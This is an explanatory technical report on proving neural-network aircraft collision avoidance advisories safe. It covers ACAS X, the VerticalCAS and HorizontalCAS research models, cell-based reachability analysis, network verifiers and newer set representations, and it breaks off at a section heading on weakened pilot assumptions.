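# Proving learned controllers safe with reachability analysis and online penalties on switching

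## Learned collision avoidance controllers and what a safety proof must cover

A learned controller is a program that steers a machine, or advises the person steering it, using a decision rule that an algorithm derived from a model or from data. Many such controllers are neural networks, functions with thousands or more adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell how a network will behave by reading those numbers. Where a wrong decision can kill people, as in aviation, regulators need grounds for trusting the controller in situations that no one has tried. One way to provide them is reachability analysis, which computes every state that the controller and the machine could enter together and checks that none is dangerous. In one well-documented case, a neural network advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Under some assumptions, its safety proof failed because the network kept changing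 its advice, and a penalty on such changes restored the proof.

### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

When air traffic controllers fail to keep aircraft apart, an on-board collision avoidance system gives the pilot a last-resort instruction. The established system is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which regulators worldwide require on large transport aircraft. Its logic is a large collection of hand-written rules. In *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010) wrote that nobody could still justify some of these rules, and that correcting one part of the logic had caused unforeseen problems in others. They suggested that engineers model how aircraft and pilots behave, and let a computer find the best logic for those models. The ACAS X family of systems follows this approach.

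The *ownship* is the aircraft that carries the collision avoidance system, and the *intruder* is the aircraft it must avoid. An *advisory* is the instruction the system gives the pilot at each decision, such as climb, descend or turn left. The systems described here make one decision a second. *Clear of conflict* is the advisory that asks for no manoeuvre. A *reversal* is a change of advisory to the opposite direction, such as from climb to descend. A safety proof must rule out a *near midair collision* (NMAC), in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

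ACAS X treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions under uncertainty. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) defines this process by a set of states *s* (where the aircraft are and how they move), a set of actions *a* (the advisories), a reward *R*(*s*, *a*), and the probability *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) that advisory *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* one step later. Because the next state may depend only on the present state and action, the state has to include the previous advisory so that the model can penalize a reversal.

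The computer then works out a score *Q*(*s*, *a*) for every pairing of a state with an advisory. All scores start at zero, and the computer updates them again and again by the Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The score of an advisory is its immediate reward plus the average value of the states it may lead to, on the assumption that the system picks the best advisory from then on. The discount factor γ makes the repeated updates settle down. Once they have settled, the decision rule, or policy, is simply to take the advisory with the highest score:

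$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a Q(s,a)$$

The optimisation weighs collision risk against nuisance to the pilot. In an invented example, an NMAC carries a penalty of 1 and any alert a penalty of 0.01. If the chance of an NMAC is 3% with no alert and 0.5% with a climb advisory, the scores are −0.03 and −0.015, and the system advises a climb. If the chances are 0.5% and 0.1%, the scores are −0.005 and −0.011, and the system does not alert. The optimisation does not require the remaining risk to be zero, so claiming that an NMAC cannot happen under the best policy requires a separate argument.

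In flight, the system looks up its current state in the table of scores. The state rarely matches a table entry exactly, so the software interpolates between neighbouring entries. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) examines a development version for airliners whose scores came from two sub-tables, one with about 700,000 interpolation points and the other with 38 million. That version could also correct the result with online penalties, which are applied at run time for factors outside the optimisation, such as the closeness of the ground. The aircraft's state is also uncertain, and Holland (2013) describes how ACAS X represents this uncertainty as a set of weighted sample states, which draw closer together as the sensor readings become more certain.

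### Standards and tables in 2026

Several members of the ACAS X family have published standards. One standard covers both ACAS Xa, for airliners, and ACAS Xo, a mode for special operations such as closely spaced parallel approaches. ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, and ACAS sXu, for small unmanned aircraft, have separate standards. In a June status report, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2026) dated the current Xa/Xo standard to June 2023 and the Xu standard to December 2020, and listed ACAS Xr, for helicopters, as work in progress. The FAA signed an equipment order tied to the Xu standard in February, according to an earlier FAA report (2026). In Europe, a regulation allows airliners to carry either ACAS Xa or the latest TCAS. FlightGlobal reported that it took effect on 10 March 2025. The other variants were not approved for European airspace when EUROCONTROL published its *ACAS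 Guide* (2025) that April.

The better evidence suggests that these systems run on lookup tables rather than neural networks. Stroeve and Kroon (2025), in *Including intent in detect-and-avoid systems for remotely piloted aircraft systems*, ran the software libraries that come with the ACAS Xu standard and report that ACAS Xu stores its scores as lookup tables totalling 5 GB. The extract of the standard's algorithm description that GlobalSpec reproduces also refers to optimised lookup tables. Bianco, however, writes in *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit* that the versions on board compress the tables with deep neural networks, but he gives no source. His claim may come from the research literature, where researchers have been proposing such compression for years. Results about the networks therefore apply to a possible replacement for the tables and do not carry over to the equipment on airliners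 today.

### Replacing the table with a network

A neural network can replace a lookup table to save memory. A table needs an entry for every combination of values of its state variables, so its size multiplies with each new variable. Adding one variable with 40 values to a 1.22 GB table would increase its size to about 49 GB, and certified avionics hardware has little storage. A network needs to store only its parameters. Julian (2020) reports in *Safe and efficient aircraft guidance and control using neural networks* that this reduces the memory needed by a factor of 1,000 or more, and that in simulations and flight tests the network could perform as well as the original policy.

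The network learns to reproduce the scores themselves, rather than only which advisory is best, because ACAS X combines the scores when several intruders are near. A network that predicts numbers is usually trained to minimise the mean squared error, but even a small error can change the decision. Suppose the table scores climb at −1.00 and descend at −1.10, and the network gives −1.06 and −1.04. Each score is off by only 0.06, yet the network now advises the pilot to descend instead of climb.

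*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) met the problem with an asymmetric loss, a measure of error that depends on the direction of the mistake. Overrating the best advisory cannot dislodge it, and neither can underrating one of the others, so these errors count as usual. Errors the other way round count for much more. Julian and Kochenderfer use a strengthened version. Let *e* be the network's score minus the table's score, *N* the number of advisories and *c* a constant, which they set to 40. The loss is then:

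$$\ell(s,a) = \begin{cases} e^2 & \text{if } a \neq \pi(s) \text{ and } e < 0 \\ e^2 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \text{ and } e \geq 0 \\ c\,(e^2 + |e|) & \text{if } a \neq \pi(s) \text{ and } e \geq 0 \\ c\,(N-1)(e^2 + |e|) & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \text{ and } e < 0 \end{cases}$$

With nine advisories, an error of 0.1 in a harmless direction adds 0.01 to the loss. The same error adds 4.4 if it overrates a wrong advisory, and 35.2 if it underrates the right one. The factor *N* − 1 compensates for each state having one best advisory and eight others. The slope of a square flattens out near zero, so without the term |*e*|, training would do little to reduce small errors, which are enough to swap two close scores. This loss makes a changed decision less likely but doesn't rule one out in any particular state.

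### VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS

Parts of the ACAS X family were still in development and closed to the public in 2019, so Julian and Kochenderfer built two open systems to study. They describe these as notional examples inspired by early versions of ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu. Neither has ever been a certified product, so a proof about either one applies to a research model.

VerticalCAS advises on climbing and descending. Its state consists of the intruder's relative altitude, the vertical rates of both aircraft, the previous advisory, and a countdown τ of up to 40 seconds until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. When τ reaches zero, only vertical distance can prevent an NMAC. The system has eight advisories besides clear of conflict: do not climb, do not descend, climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and four stronger versions of the last two, at 1,500 or 2,500 feet per minute.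 The reward function penalises unnecessary alerts, reversals, changes in the strength of an advisory, and manoeuvres that take the ownship through the intruder's altitude. The model allows each aircraft three accelerations, the middle one with probability 0.5 and the two extremes with 0.25 each, so every advisory leads to nine possible next states.

HorizontalCAS advises on turns with five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The advisory depends on the intruder's distance, bearing and relative heading, the previous advisory, and the time until vertical separation is lost, up to 80 seconds. The ownship's speed is fixed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185.

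| | VerticalCAS | HorizontalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Advisories | 9 | 5 |
| States in the table | 36.4 million | 21.8 million |
| Networks | 9, one per previous advisory | 40, one per pairing of 5 previous advisories with 8 countdown values |
| Inputs to each network | 3 | 3 |
| Storage, table to networks | 1.22 GB to 103 KB | 40.6 MB to 442 KB |
| Agreement with the table's advisory | 94.9% | 97.9% |

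All the networks are small by current standards, with five hidden layers of 25 units each. A VerticalCAS network has just under 3,000 parameters. Splitting the job among many small networks shortens the computation in flight because the system evaluates only the network that matches the previous advisory. In HorizontalCAS, the network must also match the countdown, rounded down to the nearest of the eight values.

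The networks take far less storage than the tables, but the raw figures overstate the saving for VerticalCAS. Its table covers 39 vertical rates of the intruder, whereas its networks have no input for that rate because the safety analysis considered only intruders in level flight. A table for level intruders alone would take about 31 MB, so the like-for-like compression is about 300-fold, not the nearly 12,000-fold that the raw figures give. For HorizontalCAS, five scores for each of 21.8 million states would take over 400 MB at four bytes a score, so the 40.6 MB figure presumably counts only the eight countdown values on which the networks were trained.

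The agreement figures are harder to interpret because they don't show where the disagreements occur. VerticalCAS gives a different advisory from its table about one time in twenty. These differences may hardly matter if they lie along the border between "climb" and "climb harder", but even a few in more dangerous situations could cause an NMAC.

### Why simulations and single decisions do not settle it

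Developers test collision avoidance controllers in simulation. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Can AI replace air traffic controllers* (2025) mentions millions of simulated near misses for ACAS X. Such tests are good at estimating how often a controller fails. If a million randomly drawn encounters all end safely, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about three in a million for encounters drawn the same way. But the controller could still fail in a geometry that the simulator rarely or never draws.

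Testing on a grid does not prove a controller safe. Jeannin and colleagues point out that interpolation can make an advisory the best choice in the middle of a grid cell even though it is best at none of the corners. A neural network has no grid, and its output may rise or fall between tested points in ways the tests do not reveal.

A *network verifier* proves which outputs a network can give for any input in a region, including inputs that sampling would miss. In an early use, Katz and colleagues tested prototype ACAS Xu networks for properties such as "an intruder approaching from the left leads to a strong right turn". Julian and Kochenderfer regard such properties as sanity checks. Each property concerns a single decision, while a collision results from a series of decisions and from what the aircraft do between them.

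Jeannin and colleagues give an example of an advisory that leads to a near mid-air collision (NMAC). The ownship is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and an intruder 1,200 feet above it and 4,000 feet away is descending at the same rate. The table's advisory is "do not climb", which seems sensible because the intruder is overhead. Without the advisory, the two aircraft would have passed through each other's altitude well before they met horizontally. Instead, the ownship levels off, the intruder keeps descending, and an NMAC occurs about 20 seconds later. The cause was largely a poor estimate of horizontal timing in the table, which the developers set about improving.

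Checking decisions one by one can also be too strict. In the same study, Jeannin and colleagues compared almost 649 billion table points with regions in which they had proved an advisory safe. Assuming that the pilot takes three seconds to react, they found that at 2.3% of the points the table gave an advisory they could not prove safe although a safe alternative existed. However, their model rejects any advisory that is not safe to follow indefinitely, even if ACAS X would strengthen or reverse it in time. Julian adds that a bad decision need not make a system unsafe, because the controller's earlier decisions may keep the aircraft out of the state in which it would make the bad one. Checking whether they do requires analyzing the controller and the aircraft's motion together.

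### Closed loop, reachable set and over-approximation

A thermostat can illustrate the three ideas that a safety proof needs. Suppose it reads the room temperature every ten minutes. Below 20 degrees it switches the heater on, and the room warms by one to two degrees before the next reading. At 20 degrees or above it switches the heater off, and the room cools by up to one degree. The thermostat and the room form a *closed loop*, which is a controller together with the system it steers, each affecting the other over time.

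If the room starts anywhere from 18 to 21 degrees, then after one reading and ten minutes it can be anywhere from 19 to just under 22. The range is the same after the next ten minutes and after every later reading. The *reachable set* is the set of all states the closed loop could be in at a given time, from any permitted start. Because this set has stopped changing, calculating two steps is enough to prove that no future reading will reach 22 degrees. Checking only the single decision to turn the heater off at 20 would miss the overshoot, which depends on both the heater and the ten-minute wait.

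For a neural network and two aircraft, nobody can compute the reachable set exactly, so the computation uses an *over-approximation*, a larger set that is easier to handle and contains every reachable state and perhaps some unreachable ones. In the room example, one could divide the temperatures into boxes, from 17 to 19, 19 to 21 and 21 to 23 degrees, and record only which boxes the room may be in. The middle box contains the switching point, so one has to allow for the heater coming on or staying off anywhere in that box. This includes the case where the heater comes on at almost 21 degrees and warms the room to almost 23, although the real heater never comes on at that temperature.

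An over-approximation errs only by including states the system can't reach. If the dangerous temperature is 23 degrees, the boxes are enough to prove the room safe, and the proof is as good as an exact one. If danger begins at 22.5, the boxes raise a false alarm, because the real room stays below 22. This is called a *spurious counterexample*, and smaller boxes may remove it but require more computation. When a proof fails, the cause may therefore be either the controller or the approximation.

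In the aircraft example, the network corresponds to the switching rule, and the limits on how the pilot and the intruder may manoeuvre correspond to the heater's one to two degrees. A proof has to cover every advisory the network could give in a reachable state, every motion within those limits, and every later moment at which the aircraft might still meet. It also has to state where encounters may begin, because no system can avoid an NMAC from every starting point. Jeannin and colleagues note that when two aircraft fly head-on at the same altitude and are already too close to manoeuvre, no advisory a pilot could follow will prevent one.

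## Computing every state the controlled aircraft can reach

Two aircraft can be in infinitely many states, so Julian and Kochenderfer make the check finite by dividing the state space into small boxes and keeping a list of the boxes the aircraft could be in. They update the list for each second of flight, allowing for any advisory the network might give in those boxes and any pilot response within fixed limits. If the list stops changing and no box on it contains an NMAC, then no NMAC can happen at any later time.

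### The procedure

Each box is called a *cell*. A VerticalCAS cell covers a small range of relative altitudes, a small range of ownship vertical rates, and one second of the countdown τ to the loss of horizontal separation. VerticalCAS uses a different network for each previous advisory, so each entry in the list pairs a cell *c* with a previous advisory *p*.

Before the list-keeping starts, a network verifier works out *A*(*c*, *p*), the set of advisories that the network for *p* could give anywhere in *c*. The list then begins with every cell in which the countdown stands at its maximum, because the system has not yet had a chance to act there. One second of flight takes four steps:

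1. Take each pair (*c*, *p*) on the list and look up the advisories in *A*(*c*, *p*).
2. For each of these advisories *a*, compute a region *N*(*c*, *a*) that contains every state the aircraft could be in one second later.
3. Put every cell that overlaps this region on a new list, paired with *a*.
4. Add the cells *B* at the edge of the system's range, since an intruder could first appear there at any moment.

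If *R*(*t*) is the list after *t* seconds, the update is:

$$R(t+1) = \{(c',a) : (c,p)\in R(t),\ a\in A(c,p),\ c'\cap N(c,a)\neq\emptyset\}\ \cup\ B$$

The computation stops when an NMAC cell enters the list or the list stops changing. In VerticalCAS, an NMAC cell has an altitude difference below 100 feet and a countdown of zero, so passing through the intruder's altitude with 30 seconds left does not count as an NMAC.

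This procedure treats the network and the aircraft's motion separately. The sets *A*(*c*, *p*) depend only on the network, so an analyst trying a different model of the pilot can reuse them and repeat only the list-keeping. The drawback is that the analysis allows every advisory in *A*(*c*, *p*) anywhere in the cell, as with the thermostat's middle box.

### Which advisories can occur in a cell

The analyst checks whether a network could advise a descent somewhere in a cell by asking the verifier for a point in the cell where "descend" scores at least as high as every other advisory. The verifier either returns such a point or proves that none exists, and the analysis can leave the advisory out only if it has that proof. VerticalCAS has nine advisories, so each cell takes nine queries per network.

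An earlier paper, *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019), compared sampling with two verifiers on a textbook problem in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. Sampling 100 random points in each of 341,523 cells missed one action in one cell. Even one omission invalidates a proof, because the computed set may then lack states that the real system can reach.

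The two verifiers, Reluplex and ReluVal, both rely on the networks' hidden units being rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each ReLU computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. If the sum is positive, the unit is on and outputs the sum; otherwise it is off and outputs zero. For any fixed combination of on and off units, the network is a linear function. Reluplex searches through these combinations by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs.

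ReluVal instead bounds the outputs by carrying formulas, rather than plain ranges, through the network. Suppose that in some cell, with *x* between 0 and 1, the score for "climb" is 2*x* + 1.5 and the score for "descend" is 2*x* + 1. As ranges, these are 1.5 to 3.5 and 1 to 3, which overlap, so judging by the ranges alone, either advisory could win. The formulas show that "climb" wins by 0.5 everywhere in the cell. When a cell is so large that some units could be either on or off, the formulas become approximate, and ReluVal splits the cell and repeats the analysis on the pieces.

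This approach works well for reachability because the cells are small to begin with. On the car problem, ReluVal took 73 seconds, less than half the time sampling took, while Reluplex took 57,360 seconds, or almost 16 hours. Reluplex also returned three actions that occur only just outside the cells being checked, and these disappeared when the researchers tightened its numerical tolerance. Extra actions like these can make a proof harder to complete, but they cannot make it wrong.

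### One cell over one second

Let *h* be the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship in feet, *v* the ownship's vertical rate in feet per second, and *u* its acceleration. The intruder flies level. One second later the values are:

$$h' = h - v - \tfrac{1}{2}u, \qquad v' = v + u$$

A cell gives a minimum and a maximum for *h* and for *v*, and the advisory gives a minimum and a maximum for *u*. Taking the worst combination for each line yields the bounds:

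$$h_{\min} - v_{\max} - \tfrac{1}{2}u_{\max} \;\le\; h' \;\le\; h_{\max} - v_{\min} - \tfrac{1}{2}u_{\min}$$

$$v_{\min} + u_{\min} \;\le\; v' \;\le\; v_{\max} + u_{\max}$$

In one example cell, the intruder is 200 to 210 feet above the ownship, and the ownship is climbing at 0 to 2 feet per second. The network outputs a descent advisory, and the pilot accelerates downwards at 12.2 feet per second squared. After one second, the relative altitude is between 200 − 2 + 6.1 = 204.1 feet and 210 − 0 + 6.1 = 216.1 feet, and the ownship's vertical rate is between −12.2 and −10.2 feet per second. The advised descent rate is 25 feet per second (1,500 feet per minute), so the ownship is still accelerating at the end of the second.

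These bounds form a rectangle, and parts of it are out of reach. Its lowest corner combines a relative altitude of 204.1 feet with a rate of −12.2. The intruder can be only 204.1 feet above if the ownship began by climbing at 2 feet per second, but in that case its rate is now −10.2. Julian and Kochenderfer remove such combinations with a further bound. In the sum 2*h′* + *v′* the acceleration cancels out, leaving 2*h* − *v*, and therefore:

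$$2h_{\min} - v_{\max} \;\le\; 2h' + v' \;\le\; 2h_{\max} - v_{\min}$$

For the example cell, the sum must lie between 398 and 420. The rectangle alone allows sums from 396 to 422, so the new bound cuts off two opposite corners. On a plot of altitude against rate, the rectangle has an area of 24, the trimmed region 22, and the exact region 20.

That gain is small because this example allows only one acceleration. The bound helps much more when the pilot can choose from a range. Under the "clear of conflict" advisory, the VerticalCAS analysis allows any acceleration from −3 to 3 feet per second squared. The same cell then leads to a rectangle from 196.5 to 211.5 feet and from −3 to 5 feet per second, with an area of 120. The extra bound reduces the area to 88, and the exact region has an area of 86.

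Most of the remaining looseness comes from rounding up to whole cells. Suppose the grid has a line every 10 feet and every 2 feet per second. The region from the descent advisory then touches four cells, which together span 200 to 220 feet and −14 to −10 feet per second. The analysis must treat every state in these cells as a possible starting point for the next second. If the descent continues, the computed relative altitudes at the end of that second range from 216.1 to 240.1 feet, whereas the real range is 220.4 to 234.4. After two seconds, the computed minimum separation is therefore more than four feet too small, and the analysis rounds up again before the third. Rounding adds less error when the list contains a large block of neighbouring cells, because most of the overspill from one cell then falls in cells already on the list.

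### What a fixed point proves

Suppose the real aircraft are in one of the listed cells at some moment. The verifier has proved that the network's advisory is among those the analysis considers for that cell. If the pilot stays within the assumed limits, the next state lies in the region *N*(*c*, *a*), and the analysis adds every cell that overlaps this region to the next list. The aircraft are therefore in a cell on that list one second later. Since they also start in a listed cell, the same argument applies to each second the computation covers.

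To cover all later time, the computation must reach a fixed point, a list of cells that the update leaves unchanged, like the temperature range in the thermostat example. No fixed point can exist while the countdown is running, because the cells on the list belong to a different second of the countdown after each update. Once the countdown reaches zero, it stays there and the same rule applies every second. If an update then leaves the list unchanged and the list contains no NMAC cells, no later list will contain any.

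The period after zero matters because losing horizontal separation once does not end an encounter. The intruder could fly in the same direction and at the same speed as the ownship, staying directly above or below it. The ownship would then have to keep its vertical distance indefinitely.

The list may never reach a fixed point and could instead alternate between two sets of cells, for example. Because there are finitely many cells and the rule doesn't change, the lists must eventually repeat, but this may take too many steps to be practical. Julian and Kochenderfer recommend checking for cycles, and a cycle in which no list contains an NMAC cell proves as much as a fixed point does. All of their collision avoidance runs reached a fixed point.

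A successful run therefore proves safety for every flight that meets the assumptions, but a failed run may be a spurious counterexample, because it shows only that a chain of cells leads from the start to an NMAC. A real flight might enter one of these cells near one corner, when the next step in the chain is possible only from the opposite corner, or only under an advisory that the network gives elsewhere in the cell. Something similar probably happened when Julian and Kochenderfer let the HorizontalCAS intruder fly as fast as the ownship. The proof failed, and they found that approximation errors had let the intruder come closer than it really could.

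If a run fails to prove safety, one can repeat it with smaller cells or search for a concrete flight that ends in an NMAC. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) classes such a search for a counterexample as *falsification*. Falsification is good at finding faults, but a search that finds none does not prove the controller safe.

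### The nominal proofs

Reachability analysis has to assume a narrower range of pilot behaviour than the optimisation that produced the score table. The optimisation allows a small risk of an NMAC, but the reachability analysis counts any possible NMAC as a failure. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore began with a nominal case, in which the pilot reacts at once and with exactly the expected acceleration, and widened the limits afterwards. For VerticalCAS, this acceleration is 12.2 feet per second squared for the ordinary advisories and 13.4 for the strengthened ones. When the advisory is clear of conflict, the pilot can accelerate at up to 3 feet per second squared in either direction, compared with 10.7 in the optimisation.

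They divided relative altitudes from −3,000 to 3,000 feet into 380 segments, vertical rates from −2,500 to 2,500 feet per minute into 43, and the countdown into 40. That makes 653,600 cells. Multiplying by nine networks and nine advisories gives 52.9 million queries, slightly more than the 52.5 million they report.

The VerticalCAS proof succeeded. In every listed cell, the intruder is at least 390 feet above or below the controlled aircraft when horizontal separation is lost. The list stopped changing 29 seconds later, by which time the smallest vertical distance had grown to 530 feet.

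HorizontalCAS was harder to analyse. Its networks originally took the intruder's distance and bearing as inputs, and the one-second bounds in those coordinates were very loose. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore used networks trained on the distance ahead and the distance to the side. Turns still cause difficulty because these distances are relative to the ownship's nose. In a strong turn of 3.5 degrees per second, the ownship moves only about 6 feet sideways in the first second, but the turn also rotates the frame of reference, which shifts an intruder 10,000 feet ahead by about 610 feet to the side. The analysis bounds each term of the motion separately, adds the extremes and then rotates the result, so its regions are looser than those for VerticalCAS.

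In the nominal case, the intruder flies straight, the ownship flies straight unless it has an advisory, and turns are exactly 1.5 degrees per second if weak and 3.5 if strong. The starting list contains all positions, even those directly above or below the ownship, because the aircraft are still 80 seconds from losing vertical separation. As that time runs down, an empty region opens around the ownship, and it remains when the list stops changing.

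| | VerticalCAS | HorizontalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 653,600 | 74.1 million |
| Verifier queries | 52.5 million | 14.8 billion |
| CPU time for the queries | 5.54 hours | 227 hours |
| Average time per query | 0.38 milliseconds | 0.055 milliseconds |
| Fixed point, after the countdown reaches zero | 29 seconds | 115 seconds |
| Proven separation | 390 feet vertically at zero, 530 feet at the fixed point | 1,046 feet horizontally |
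| NMAC threshold | 100 feet | 500 feet |

Both proofs leave a margin of at least twice the NMAC distance. The horizontal margin is less comfortable than it looks, because that proof assumes the intruder never turns and flies 15 feet per second slower than the ownship.

### Cell size and dimension

The analyst can choose cells that differ from the grid of the score table. Julian and Kochenderfer made the VerticalCAS cells small where the intruder is at nearly the same altitude, because a few feet there can determine whether an NMAC cell gets onto the list, and larger elsewhere to save computation. The altitude segments average about 16 feet.

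Cells that are too large can cause false alarms. If the aircraft drift slowly through a cell, the region they could occupy one second later may overlap that same cell. The analysis then puts the cell back on the list every second and can never rule out that the aircraft are stuck there. Julian and Kochenderfer dealt with this in the car problem by dividing every such cell until none of the resulting cells led back to itself.

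Computing time can grow more slowly than the number of cells, because verifiers are faster on small regions. The average query in HorizontalCAS took about a seventh of the time it took in VerticalCAS, although the HorizontalCAS networks also have fewer outputs. The choice of verifier also makes a large difference. A first VerticalCAS analysis in the earlier paper used Reluplex, with a coarser grid and slightly smaller networks, and took 175 CPU-hours to answer 32.8 million queries. The later analysis used ReluVal and answered 60% more queries in about one thirtieth of the time.

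In a further run on HorizontalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer removed from the starting list a circle containing every position from which an intruder could come within 2,000 feet of the ownship if the ownship flew straight for a given time. With a time of 24 seconds, the circle reaches 11,600 feet ahead of the ownship, and the proof succeeded. With 20 seconds, it reaches 10,000 feet ahead, and an NMAC cell became reachable. The network's decisions about more distant intruders are therefore not needed for safety, and coarser cells would probably be enough for them.

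The main obstacle is the number of state variables, because each new one multiplies the number of cells, as it does the entries of a score table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) uses a version of VerticalCAS whose networks also take the intruder's vertical rate as an input, which raises the training grid for each network from about 104,000 points to just over 4 million. If the reachability analysis divided the intruder's rate into 43 segments, like the ownship's, it would need 28 million cells and, at the same time per query, about 240 CPU-hours, which is feasible and comparable to HorizontalCAS. Another variable with 43 segments would bring the total to over 10,000 CPU-hours. The one-second regions also become harder to compute in more dimensions, particularly if the motion is nonlinear.

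### Verifiers and set representations in 2025 and 2026

Verifiers have improved a great deal since ReluVal. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains a leading one, α,β-CROWN, for control engineers. α,β-CROWN encloses the output of each undecided unit between two straight lines. If the sum entering a ReLU lies between −1 and 3, for instance, the output cannot exceed the line that rises from 0 at one end to 3 at the other. The verifier then works backwards from the network's output through the layers, combining these lines into a single linear bound on the quantity of interest, such as the difference between two scores.

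α,β-CROWN typically searches for a counterexample first, then tries to prove the property with one bound for the whole region, and splits the region only if both attempts fail. It can split along the input that affects the bound most. If the bound changes by 3 per foot across 10 feet of altitude, and by 5 per foot per second across 2 feet per second of vertical rate, the total changes are 30 and 10, so it splits the altitude. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. Julian and Kochenderfer laid out their grid by hand and named automatic division as future work, and this kind of splitting is one way to do it. If time runs out first, the verifier reports the result as unknown. A reachability analysis can still handle an unknown result safely by keeping the advisory in the set for that cell.

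Developers compare their verifiers in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 25 benchmarks, nine of them in an extended track. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how the organisers compared the speed and scalability of every tool on standard hardware. The competitions mostly test networks on their own. A verifier that does well in them should answer the queries for each cell faster, but the losses from rounding and from the motion bounds remain.

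Those losses have led other researchers to give up the grid and describe the reachable set by a formula. One such description is the zonotope, a shape made by adding line segments to a centre point. The exact region for clear of conflict in the example above is a zonotope:

$$\begin{pmatrix} h' \\ v' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 204 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} + \xi_1 \begin{pmatrix} 5 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} + \xi_2 \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} + \xi_3 \begin{pmatrix} -1.5 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad -1 \le \xi_i \le 1$$

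The three segments represent the uncertainty in the starting altitude, the starting rate and the acceleration. A network that sends some aircraft up and others down produces a set in separate pieces, which a zonotope cannot represent exactly because it has no gaps or dents. A *hybrid zonotope* can, because it adds coefficients that must be exactly −1 or 1, and equations relating the coefficients. With *n* of these two-valued coefficients, one formula can describe up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> pieces. A ReLU is either on or off, so a hybrid zonotope can also represent a ReLU network exactly.

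Siefert, Bird and colleagues (2023), in *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition*, applied this to a benchmark version of VerticalCAS. They combined the networks, the advisory logic and the aircraft's motion into a single set in 2.8 seconds, and in another 0.8 seconds they showed that an unsafe state is reachable. The sets are exact in this case, so the model can actually reach the unsafe state, which is not an artifact of approximation. This does not contradict the VerticalCAS proof, because the benchmark has smaller networks, different accelerations and a much later start, with 25 seconds left on the countdown. The computation times are not directly comparable either, because the benchmark analysis covered ten seconds and altitude differences of 100 to 400 feet, where only four of the nine advisories can occur.

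In the 2022 and 2023 rounds of a competition for systems with neural controllers, three of the four closed-loop tools could not compute reachable sets for this benchmark. The fourth, NNV, did so by assuming that the pilot always chooses one particular acceleration. General-purpose tools tend to be built for controllers that output a number, such as a torque. The controller in this benchmark instead outputs an advisory, which switches between networks and leaves the pilot a choice. CORA and JuliaReach, two of the three tools that failed, entered the competition again in 2026, together with CROWN-Reach and immrax.

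Hybrid zonotopes also scale better with dimension than grids do. A grid with 10 sample points per variable has a million points for six variables, whereas Siefert and colleagues show that the size of their description grows only as a polynomial in the number of variables. Their method can still be slow. On a pendulum with a small set of starting states, it took 312 seconds, while three of the four competing tools took less than one second. On a larger starting set it took 40 minutes, but it was the only tool that finished with a usable result. Dividing the larger set into 160 parts let NNV produce a usable result too.

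The two-valued coefficients account for much of the computation, because each undecided unit adds one at every time step. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) lets the user limit how many there are. The method uses CROWN bounds to identify the undecided units, treats the units with the largest approximation error exactly, and replaces the rest with a simpler enclosure. It can also run backwards from a dangerous state to find all the starting states that lead there. For an aircraft, that would show which encounters could become dangerous, but Zhang and Xu use a different type of network and have not tried the method on collision avoidance.

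Taylor models, which describe a set by a polynomial plus an error interval, have produced the most striking recent results for systems with many variables. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) combines them with CROWN bounds on a graphics processor. The method computed 100 steps in 0.2 seconds for six coupled quadrotors, a system with 72 state variables, which is too many for any grid to cover. The sets were on average 1.37 times as wide in position as those found by dense sampling, which underestimates the true width.

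The method is weaker over long periods. When Shen and Chou extended the horizon fivefold for a quadrotor with a neural controller, 42% of the runs ended with infinitely large sets. In the other runs, the median volume was 18.6 times that of the sampled set. Splitting the starting set reduced the share of runs with infinite sets to 24% and the median ratio to 6.2. This is a serious limitation for collision avoidance, because the VerticalCAS proof covers 69 seconds and the HorizontalCAS proof 195, and both then need a fixed point. With cells, a fixed point can be found by comparing two lists. Shen and Chou compute reachable sets over a finite horizon, so a proof for all later time would need a further argument.

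## Weakening the assumptions until the proof fails

The nominal proofs assume that the pilot obeys every advisory immediately and with exactly the expected acceleration. No pilot does that, so Julian and Kochenderfer relaxed the assumptions until an NMAC became reachable. No controller could prevent some of these failures, and some may come from the approximation. The failure most relevant to this report occurs when a pilot reacts late and the network keeps reversing its advice, which can hold two aircraft at almost the same altitude.

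### Firm limits instead of probabilities

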